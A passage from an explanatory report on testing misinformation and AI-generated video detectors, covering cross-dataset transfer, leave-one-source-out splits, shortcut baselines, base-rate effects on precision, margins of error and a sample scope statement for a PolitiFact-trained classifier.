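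Some apparent false alarms may be correct. Bolsonaro repeated many claims, but Aos Fatos linked to only one occurrence of each, and the researchers treated every unmatched passage as not false. A detector that flagged a repeated claim in another recording could therefore be scored as wrong.

Replacing the false passages with the journalists' tidied-up wording raised the best macro-F1 to 0.81. Matos and colleagues take this as evidence that transcripts are hard to work with. But they left the other passages as transcribed speech, so the detector could also have learned to tell written sentences from spoken ones.

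They also trained detectors on earlier months and tested them on the next month. Monthly macro-F1 ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, so in the worst months the detectors did about as well as one that never flags anything. Scores fell in the second half of 2022, around the presidential election, even when the training data included all the previous months.

In a cross-dataset test, the researchers trained on Bolsonaro's recordings and tested on 77 videos in which voters alleged fraud in the 2022 election. The best macro-F1 was 0.72 in the paper's text but 0.71 in its table. This is encouraging because the speakers were different, but the two collections are otherwise very similar. Both are in Brazilian Portuguese, concern national politics and rely on Aos Fatos.

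The transfer score also depended heavily on how many ordinary passages the researchers kept for training. The best result came from keeping ten for every false passage. Keeping 75, which had worked best on Bolsonaro's own recordings, gave only 0.58. A developer without labels for the voters' videos would probably have chosen 75. The test set has only 78 false passages. They make up 3.9 percent of it, more than five times the share in Bolsonaro's recordings, which makes good precision easier to achieve.

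### AI-generated footage and false claims

Detecting AI-generated footage doesn't show whether the accompanying claim is false. The Hangzhou police video is misleading but contains no generated footage, while a news report about a real earthquake could include a generated scene.

Luo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis*, built a dataset that separates these cases. They took 1,687 real news videos and 1,631 misleading ones from FakeSV, nearly all made from existing footage. They generated a new video for each and kept the original text, so about half the generated videos accompany true stories and the rest accompany false ones. Their detector, a vision-language model, classified each video as real news, misleading use of existing footage, or generated footage. The table shows its F1 score for each class with different inputs.

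| Class | Text only | Frames only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Misleading use of existing footage | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| AI-generated footage | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The detector could identify generated footage almost perfectly from the frames alone, but was much worse at deciding whether a video made from existing footage was misleading. Half the test videos were generated, so its overall accuracy of 84.8 percent overstates how well it did on existing footage. The dataset also labels all generated footage as fake, even when the story is true, so a viewer can't tell from a correct answer whether the event happened.

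Luo and colleagues tested the detector on ordinary real and fake videos. It was 75.4 percent accurate on FakeSV, the source of its training material, but only 49.1 percent accurate on FakeTT, down from 58.6 percent before this training. They attribute the weak FakeTT result to TikTok's filters, abrupt cuts and sensational text, along with the balance of labels.

### Detecting footage from unfamiliar generators

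Detectors of generated video can also have the single-source problem, since they may learn the traces of one video generator. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on footage from Open-Sora, an open-source generator, and tested them on 20 open-source models or versions. Several of the ten general video classifiers had a perfect AUC on Open-Sora, but the ten averaged between 0.66 and 0.84 across all 20. One fell from 1.00 on Open-Sora to 0.49 on Wan 2.1, slightly worse than guessing.

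Training on several generators appears to help a great deal. *Mind the Rift* (2026) describes a detector that trained on six generators at a time and caught an average of 97.9 percent of videos from the seventh. Most of these generators are fairly old, but *EA-Swin* (2026) reports similar results for a detector whose training data included videos from Veo 3 and Sora 2, newer models from Google and OpenAI. Its accuracy was 97.4 percent on generators it had not trained on, compared with 98.7 percent on those it had.

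Luo and colleagues' detector transferred well even though all its generated training videos came from one model, Hunyuan Video. It detected 93.5 percent of videos from five other generators, though only 77 percent of those from Sora 2. The new videos were generated from the same prompts as some of the Hunyuan test videos, so the subject matter hardly changed. Because this test contained no real footage, it didn't measure false alarms.

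Averages can also hide serious failures on particular kinds of video. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) reports 86 percent accuracy on one unfamiliar generator but clearly worse results on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. Accuracy was 36.6 percent on videos that Stable Video Diffusion made from still images.

A detector's score on one generator's videos doesn't necessarily show how well it transfers to unfamiliar generators. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.79 on videos from Cosmos-3 Nano, a recent model that simulates physical scenes, but warns that such a score measures transfer only if the detector's developers used none of that generator's videos in training or model selection.

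## What tests should come before a claim of wider coverage?

A test supports a claim about new material only if the test items differ from the training data in the way the claim describes. A random split of PolitiFact claims measures only how well a detector does on more PolitiFact claims from the same years. Few researchers test much more widely than this. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on detecting misinformation and found that fewer than 10 percent tested on current data and fewer than 5 percent in real time. The few that tested in real time reported steep drops in performance.

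The table pairs six common claims with the least demanding test that would support each one.

| Claim: the detector works | Least test that would support it | What that test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| On other fact-checkers | Claims from at least two sites absent from its training data, with the label mapping fixed beforehand and a score for each site | Whether it works on claims that no fact-checker chose to check |
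| On other publishers | Whole publishers held out, in several different divisions, with a label for each article | How it does on publishers unlike any in the collection |
| On another platform | A random sample of raw posts from that platform, labelled by people | How it does on a third platform, or in another language |
| On images | Pictures and captions that each appear in both true and false pairs, as in VERITE, plus a sample of ordinary posts and text-only and image-only baselines | Whether it can detect kinds of manipulation missing from the test |
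| On video | A separately built collection about different events, with title-only and transcript-only baselines and separate scores for real and generated footage | How it does on long recordings or future video generators |
| On future news | Items published after the developer froze the detector and, for a language model, after its knowledge cutoff | How long the accuracy will last, or whether it will survive a major event |

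The test in the first row uses two sites because a single one might happen to resemble PolitiFact. Even two are a small sample of the world's fact-checkers, so the developer should name both sites in the claim.

### Holding out whole sources

In *leave-one-source-out* testing, a developer with data from five sites trains five detectors, each on a different four of the sites, and tests each detector on the site left out. The worst score deserves as much attention as the average, since a new site could be as difficult as the hardest of the five.

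The developer of a detector trained only on PolitiFact has no second site to hold out for testing. Holding out speakers or topics within PolitiFact helps to find shortcuts the detector has learned, but a claim that it works on other sites requires a cross-dataset test.

Researchers need to remove duplicates before splitting the data into training and test sets, or copies of the same item will end up in both. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, found that about 22 percent of 6.7 million articles from the NELA collections were duplicates. Searching for exact copies isn't enough, because people often change a word or two when they repost something. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, split four rumour collections at random and found that between 14 and about 30 percent of the test posts were within about 20 single-character edits of a training post.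 BERT labelled 352 of these 371 near-copies correctly.

Which articles are held out of training can matter more than whether any are held out. Verhoeven and colleagues cleaned the NELA articles, which came from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022, and trained a version of DeBERTa several times, leaving out a different group of articles each time. The table shows its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels and depends less on the base rate than F1 does.

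| Held out of training | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on the held-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
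| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Five of these rows cover particular kinds of unseen publisher, and the loss ranges from almost nothing to about two-thirds of the score. A developer could report that the detector works on new publishers after holding out only conspiracy sites, or that it doesn't after holding out right-leaning publishers. Developers therefore have to specify which publishers were missing from training. The labels are publisher grades, so none of the rows measures whether DeBERTa could tell a true article from a false one by the same publisher.

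Verhoeven and colleagues also reduced the training data to the most prolific publisher in each grade. The training sets still had hundreds of thousands of articles, but the average performance gap between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.10 to 0.50. A developer with only one or two sources would therefore get a far too optimistic estimate from a leave-out test on somebody else's more varied collection.

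The validation data needs the same care. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) describes a test that trains a detector on left-leaning publishers and splits right-leaning ones between the validation and test sets. Because the validation score decides when training stops, labels from right-leaning publishers influence the final model. A developer moving to a truly new source wouldn't have such labels. The leave-one-dataset-out test in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* is stricter because its validation items come only from the training datasets.

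Holding out a publisher is a weaker test for a prompted language model, because the model's training data may already include information about that publisher. Verhoeven and colleagues tested two reasoning models on a sample of 28,000 articles. The models scored 0.46 and 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the trained detectors, and their written reasoning often mentioned people and outlets whose reliability they seemed to have learned about in training. That knowledge is useful, but it won't extend to new outlets. Testing performance on those requires publishers that were unknown when the model's training ended.

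### Baselines that ought to do badly

Several simple baselines can show whether a collection is a fair test. They use too little information to judge truth, so a high score suggests that the labels follow from something other than truth.

A *metadata-only baseline* uses every column, such as subject, date or speaker, except the text. If it does well, the developer should remove those columns or explain why they would be available and equally informative when the detector is in use. A *word-count baseline* is a simple linear model that ignores word order. The developer should compare it with the full detector and check which words have the largest weights.

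A *small-sample baseline* is a model trained on only 1 or 2 percent of the training data. On ISOT, the corpus that Verma audited, such a model reached an F1 of 0.68 with 135 articles and 0.87 with 271. Even 271 examples are too few to learn to check political news, but they are enough to learn to recognise Reuters articles.

The *single-modality baseline*, usually associated with images, is useful whenever a detector combines several inputs. Xiao and Mayer repeated a 2018 study of news websites by Baly and colleagues, whose classifier used articles, Wikipedia pages, social media accounts, web addresses and traffic. Text alone did about as well as the full set of inputs in 11 of 12 comparisons. Describing that classifier as combining many independent signals would overstate what most of them contributed.

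Verma also checked the testing software by shuffling the labels at random, which should produce an AUC near 0.5. The result was 0.497. A higher figure would mean that information about the test labels was leaking into training. All the tests on linear models took about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor, so computing time is not a good reason to omit them.

A collection with a low baseline score may still contain shortcuts, because a larger model may find cues that a word count misses. One simple way to look for these cues is to change the facts in an article and keep the style. Xiao and Mayer took short excerpts from 100 true Reuters articles and 100 true *New York Times* articles, all from May 2023, and falsified half of each set by changing names, numbers and verbs. A neural network trained on ISOT, whose developers had reported almost perfect accuracy on ISOT, was about 50 percent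 accurate on both edited sets. Some of the paper's more detailed error rates are hard to reconcile with one another, but the overall accuracy is clear enough.

### A fresh sample from the target

Existing datasets can't fully represent the setting where a developer wants to use a detector, so someone has to sample and label items from that setting.

1. Write down the target, including the platform, language, period and kind of item, and fix the label mapping.
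2. Draw items at random from everything that meets the description. Items that users reported or fact-checkers picked have already been through a selection.
3. Have at least two people label each item without seeing the detector's score. Let them answer that an item makes no claim or can't be assessed.
4. Freeze the detector and its threshold, then run it once.
5. Report the results for each source and each modality separately, with the number of items and a margin of error.

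The labels chosen in the first step can change how much misinformation there appears to be. Xiao and Mayer cite a study by Bozarth and colleagues in which the share of misinformation in 2016 election news ranged from 2 to 40 percent, depending on which reference website supplied the labels. If the developer tried several mappings and kept the one with the best score, that score would be weak evidence of how well the detector works.

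A developer may use some labels from the target platform to choose the detector's threshold, as long as the test uses other items. With 500 labelled posts, for instance, the developer could use 100 to set the threshold and 400 to measure the result. A good result would then support the claim that the detector works on this platform after adjustment with 100 local labels, which is useful but weaker than the claim that it works without adjustment.

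Reporting accuracy separately for each group reveals poor results that an overall figure can hide. If a detector is 90 percent accurate on 9,000 text posts and 50 percent accurate on 1,000 videos, its overall accuracy is 86 percent, even though it misclassifies half the videos.

### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose that a detector catches 95 percent of false items and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. If *r* is its recall, *a* its false-alarm rate and π the base rate, its precision is

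$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

If 46 percent of 10,000 items are false, as in Verma's random split, the detector catches 4,370 of the 4,600 false items and wrongly flags 270 of the 5,400 true ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 94 percent. If only 1 percent of the items are false, the detector at the same error rates catches 95 false items and wrongly flags 495 true ones, so its precision falls to about 16 percent.

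Measured base rates on real platforms vary a lot. SIMODS, a project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, measures misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain (*SIMODS Report 2*, 2026). The shares in this table come from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*. The last column applies the formula to the same imaginary detector.

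| Platform | Misinformation among posts on public-interest topics | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 20% | 83% |
| Facebook | About 13% | 74% |
| X | About 11% | 70% |
| Instagram and YouTube | About 8% | 62% |
| LinkedIn | About 2% | 28% |

The shares give more weight to posts that more people saw, and they cover only public-interest topics. The share across all posts, including holiday photographs and football results, would probably be much lower. Shares can also change over time. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that TikTok's share had risen to about 25 percent by October 2025.

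The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because they are calculated with the same recall and false-alarm rate for every platform. A developer who has measured only precision on a balanced test set should also report recall and the false-alarm rate, so that readers can calculate precision for their own base rate. Readers would still need to check that both rates hold on their material.

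### How many items are enough?

For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent items, the approximate 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a detector scores 80 percent on 400 items, the 95 percent margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 76 to 84 percent. A second detector that scores 82 percent on a different sample of 400 isn't clearly better. Halving the margin would take 1,600 items.

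The formula assumes that each item provides separate information, but a detector tends to get articles from the same publisher right or wrong together. Suppose the 400 items include 40 from each of 10 publishers, and the correlation between results from the same publisher is a modest 0.1. The sample is equivalent to 400/(1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 82 independent items, and the margin of error grows to nearly 9 points. Adding publishers would reduce the margin much faster than adding articles from the same ten.

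A narrow interval from a random split doesn't show how much a detector's score would vary across publishers. Verma's best linear classifier had an F1 of 0.9905 on ISOT, with an interval from 0.9883 to 0.9928. That interval accounts for the random choice of test articles but not for a change of publisher, which shifted the average accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa by more than 16 points. To estimate the uncertainty from changing publishers, a developer has to repeat the test with different publishers held out.

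### Three sets of recommendations

Zhou and colleagues, Thibault and colleagues, and Verma each end their studies with advice on testing. Their advice differs partly because they studied different data.

Zhou and colleagues mostly studied articles labelled according to their publisher. They ask dataset builders to collect from varied sources, label individual articles where possible, inspect the most predictive words and run a word-count baseline. They ask model developers to test on unseen publishers and dates, on publishers with few articles, and on several datasets that differ in subject and style.

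Verma, who studied one corpus, gives the most specific list of tests. It includes the metadata-only and small-sample baselines, a count of test articles copied from the training data, and a split by source or topic. If the base rate changes between tests, Verma recommends reporting average precision and an F1 recalculated at the original base rate. Verma also advises against treating a good validation score as a sign that a detector will transfer, and writes, "Report a shifted evaluation or report nothing about generalisation."

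Thibault and colleagues examined dozens of datasets, many of them collections of claims, and propose a general practice called *Evaluation Quality Assurance*. Researchers should first check their data and scoring method before trusting the results. This involves reading at least 25 random items that the detector got right and 25 that it got wrong, and running numerical checks such as the tests for telltale keywords, dates and unassessable claims. Researchers should then report which problems the checks couldn't rule out. For example, if a detector is meant for many subjects but was tested only on politics, they should state that limitation. Thibault and colleagues suggest that even one paragraph in the methods section would help.

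Reading 50 random items is a good way to find common faults. A fault that affects 10 percent of items has about a 0.5 percent chance of being missed, while one that affects 2 percent has more than a one-in-three chance. Reading the correct answers matters too, because a detector can be right for a bad reason. Two experts read GPT-4's explanations for 100 correct answers on LIAR-New. They agreed that 76 were valid and one was invalid, but reached no shared judgment on the other 23.

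For a detector trained on PolitiFact, Thibault and colleagues' check for claims that cannot be assessed is probably the most important of these recommendations. Neither of the other two lists includes it, and LIAR fails it. Verma's count of copied articles matters more for collections of news stories and posts, where the same text often appears several times.

### The disagreement over dates

Zhou et al. and Verma both found that testing on later articles made little difference. Zhou et al. still recommend splitting by date, in case a stronger model memorises events. Verma recommends splitting by source or topic instead, because a date split can look realistic while still letting the model use the main shortcut.

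Mu and colleagues argue much more strongly for splitting data by date, and recommend that researchers always do so for rumour detection. They compared random splits with date splits on four collections of social media rumours. BERT's macro-F1 fell from 87.9 percent with random splits to 52.9 percent with date splits on Twitter15, but only from 91.2 to 87.5 percent on the Chinese collection Weibo.

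These results make sense given what stays the same over time in each dataset. In ISOT, Reuters' style stayed the same. In Twitter15, many posts repeat the same rumour within a few days, so a random split lets the detector recognise rumours it has already seen. A date split removes most of these repeats. Verhoeven and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Detectors trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 did about equally well on one another's years. Scores were worst on 2017, and they closely followed the number of publishers the years shared.

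Near-identical posts explain only part of the drop on Twitter15. With those posts removed from the random test set, BERT still classified 102 of the remaining 114 correctly (89 percent), compared with 85 of 148 (57 percent) under the date split. The rest of the random split's advantage must come from looser similarities, such as different posts about the same event. Test sets therefore need to be separated by event or date even after near-copies are removed.

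A date split can also leave a date shortcut in place. In Weibo and Twitter16, the rumours and the ordinary posts come from separate periods, so Mu and colleagues had to split each class by date separately. The detector could still have used signs of the period to tell the classes apart. Thibault and colleagues' date-only test is a useful addition because it would reveal that problem before anyone trained a detector.

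The chronological order of training and test data also matters. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) compares training on older rumours and testing on newer ones with doing the reverse. The reverse test can help show how much a collection changes over time, but only the forward test resembles real use, where a detector classifies news that appears after its training data.

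Verma is right that we learn little about other publishers from a date split, and Mu and colleagues are right that a random split can make performance on new rumours look much better than it is. A developer who wants to claim that a detector works on both later items and new sources should report three results: later items from familiar sources, earlier items from new sources, and later items from new sources. The third is the closest to real use, and if it is low, the first two help explain why.

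### Are these tests worth the trouble?

Developers wanted to reuse PolitiFact's labels because labels from a new source are expensive, but the expense depends on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, 1 percent of them false, and the detector above flags 5,900 posts. Labelling a random 200 of the flagged posts, which a small team could do in a few weeks, would estimate the detector's precision of 16 percent to within about 5 percentage points.

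Recall is much harder to estimate. The detector misses only 50 false posts among the 94,100 it didn't flag, so a random sample of 200 of those would most likely contain none. But even with none in the sample, up to 1.5 percent of the unflagged posts, or about 1,400, could be false, which would make the detector's recall only about 40 percent instead of 95. A developer with a small budget can therefore support a claim about precision, but should avoid saying what share of false posts the detector catches.

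Another objection is that many detectors rank posts so that human fact-checkers know where to look first, rather than making final decisions. Xiao and Mayer consider this use a promising direction for research. Lower precision can be acceptable for it. A detector with 16 percent precision would be unsuitable for removing posts automatically, but it could save checkers a great deal of time, because they would read about six flagged posts for each false one, compared with 100 if they picked posts at random.

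A ranking still has to work on the new source. The PolitiFact-trained detectors with AUCs of about 0.6 on GossipCop would save much less time. If checkers can read 100 posts a day, the developer should measure how many of the top 100 are false and compare that with a simple alternative, such as sorting by user reports. The checkers' verdicts can serve as new labels, but only for posts that the detector ranked highly. Adding a few random posts to each day's list would help show which false posts the detector misses.

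No test set covers everything, because there will always be another platform, another election or a new way to edit video. Developers should therefore claim only as much coverage as their evidence supports. A broad claim such as "detects fake news on social media" can fail on a single platform. Developers can more easily test a claim about English posts on one platform in one year, and they can check regular small samples after launch to see whether it remains true.

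### A scope statement for a PolitiFact detector

Suppose a developer trains a linear classifier on LIAR, and it labels 62 percent of the dataset's 1,267 test statements correctly. An honest description of the classifier's scope, which the developer could widen after each further test, might read as follows.

> This detector scores short English statements about American politics. It was trained on PolitiFact's verdicts in the LIAR dataset, most of them from 2007 to 2016. "Fake" means that PolitiFact rated a statement Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire, and "real" includes statements rated Half True. On 1,267 other statements from the same dataset, 44 percent of them fake, the detector gave the correct label 62 percent of the time (95 percent interval: 59 to 65). Always answering "real" would have been correct 56 percent of the time. PolitiFact's journalists chose every statement in the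 test, so the result does not apply to political speech in general. The detector uses only the words of a statement and looks up no evidence. More than a quarter of the statements in LIAR may be impossible to assess from their text, even with a web search. We have not tested the detector on later statements, other fact-checking sites, whole articles or social media posts, so we do not know how accurate it would be on them. It cannot process images, audio or video. Its score alone is not sufficient grounds to label, demote or remove anything.
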